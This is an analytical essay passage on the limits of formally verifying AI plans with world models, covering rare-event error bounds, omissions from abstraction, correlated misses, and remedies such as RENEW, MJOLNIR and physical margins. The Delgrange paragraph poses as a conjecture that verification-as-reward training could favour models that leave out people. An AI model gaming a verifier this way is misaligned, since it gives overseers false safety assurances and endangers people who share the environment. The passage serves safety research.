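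Even a highly capable AI can lack rare events. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent which can reliably achieve long sequences of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that one can recover this model from its choices. If the agent does as well as possible on tasks with up to 101 sub-goals, the recovered probability of an event with true probability P is wrong by at most

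√(2P(1 − P)/100).

The error bound is 0.07 for an event with a probability of one half. For an event with a probability of 0.0001, it is 0.0014, which is 14 times the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can observe everything and that the environment's rules never change, neither of which is true of a real laboratory.

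Abstraction is another documented cause of omissions, at least in models of software. Nasrabadi and colleagues had to leave out most of their model of WhatsApp before a prover could finish. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that a world model may keep all the information needed for its task but drop information needed for safety. For example, a model that predicts only delivery times may treat two corridors of equal length as interchangeable, even though people work in one of them. Djaffal and colleagues also found omissions in generated world models, but did not establish their cause.

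Training could strengthen an AI's incentive to leave out whatever is hard to certify, but this is only a conjecture. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a system in which this could happen. A language model writes a world model as a program, a verifier checks it, and successful verification serves as a reward for training the language model further. Suppose the language model writes ten models of the laboratory, and three of them leave out people. The verifier proves safety in all three, but in only one of the seven that include a person who might switch off the fan. Three of the four rewarded models then leave out people, compared with three of the ten written.

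No published experiment seems to have tested for this effect. Delgrange's system would also act in the real environment and revise its models using what it observes, which could correct some omissions. Whether it corrects them fast enough depends on how often the omitted event occurs and how much harm it does the first time.

A model's writer and reviewer may also overlook the same thing. After the Cruise accident, some of the company's staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", though Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a car could knock a pedestrian into another lane. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that components that share data or internal representations can fail together. This remains a conjecture for AI systems, because nobody seems to have measured how often an AI writer and an AI reviewer miss the same channel in a world model.

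### Remedies for unknown channels

Proving a plan safe in a set of models helps only if at least one of them contains the channel, as the hospital generator example showed. Safe policy improvement, which Delgrange discusses, has the same limit. It considers every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it does better than the current one in all of them. The modeller could allow for unknown ducts by letting vapour pass between any two rooms, but the verifier would then reject almost every experiment that produces vapour.

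Differences between models can at least indicate where to look. *RENEW*, a method developed by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, trains several models on the same data and finds the situations in which their predictions differ most. A judge then chooses the more realistic of two imagined sequences of events, and the method adjusts the models accordingly. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 such comparisons raised the models' accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%, while questions about randomly chosen situations raised it to only 93.2%. The judge in these tests was a program that knew the true rules, not a person. A person would easily spot an agent passing through a wall, but not invisible vapour missing from a picture of a room. Models trained on the same records may also all omit the vapour, in which case comparing them might not reveal the omission.

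A verifier can instead certify only what the data cover. Delgrange imagines a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. This rule excludes some useful routes. It also fails where the data are plentiful but the sensors miss the hazard, as with a spill in a busy part of the laboratory.

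Tightening the certified limit on the probability of harm from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ helps very little, because the five plans still look safe and their true probability of harm is still 0.1. Physical margins are more useful because they can limit harm by routes nobody has thought of. A laboratory that never keeps more than a gram of a toxic substance can't release a kilogram through any duct, including one nobody knew about. The operator can also select less strictly by score. If the five dangerous plans are among the 100 with the best scores, choosing at random from those 100 reduces the probability of harm from 0.1 to about 0.005, though the experiment would be somewhat slower.

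Monitoring can catch an effect without identifying its cause. After dragging a woman 20 feet, the Cruise taxi stopped because its wheels were slipping too much, but its software did not connect the slipping with her. A trial period can miss a harmful effect entirely. A plan that causes harm one time in ten has a 35% chance of getting through ten trials without an incident.

Engineers can also simplify the environment so that a model of it is more likely to be complete. Worden gives the example of a steam locomotive, whose safety case need not consider streets, fields and beaches because it runs on rails. A sealed laboratory without people would have no chemist to switch off the fan, much as measurement-device-independent key distribution removed the need to trust the detectors. But Liverpool's robots are useful partly because they can share a laboratory with people, and walls don't block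 every channel. Layzell's circuits sensed the soldering iron through the mains, despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering.

Using several modellers reduces the risk of omitting a channel only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If three modellers each miss a channel 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. But if one channel in ten is unknown to everybody, adding modellers can't bring that figure below 10%. Using AI systems from different companies may help less than using people with different jobs. A maintenance worker, for example, may know about a duct that isn't in any drawing the AI systems have read.

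AI agents can also search for omissions directly. In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used them to find flaws in the firmware and circuit designs of roots of trust, the components that check a computer's software as it starts. Maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown flaws. In a test with 34 known bugs, the agents reported 10 using one language model and 17 using a stronger one. With the weaker model, the search agents had found 18, but the review agents wrongly dismissed eight of them. Across five scans of the same code, 16 of 25 issues turned up in only one scan, so repeating the search is worthwhile.

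MacDonald and colleagues gave the agents a short description of each project's trust boundaries and main threats, and assumed that the hardware outside each target behaves as specified. A search under that assumption would not discover a new hardware flaw like Rowhammer. Agents searching a world model would have the same difficulty if they worked only from its text and published descriptions of laboratories.

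Finding channels that no text describes requires changing things in the real environment and measuring the results. Xu and colleagues did this for robots by carrying out altered actions and retraining the world models on what happened. The retrained models wrongly predicted success for 30% to 43% of failed actions in simulation, down from about 80%, and for 33% on a real robot arm, down from 90%. However, one retrained model in simulation also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful actions, up from 31%.

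In the laboratory, an AI could propose releasing a harmless gas near the flask and measuring its concentration in every other room. The test would reveal the duct if the gas reached a detector, but because it measures only gas, it would miss that a competitor can learn about an order from the length of a queue.
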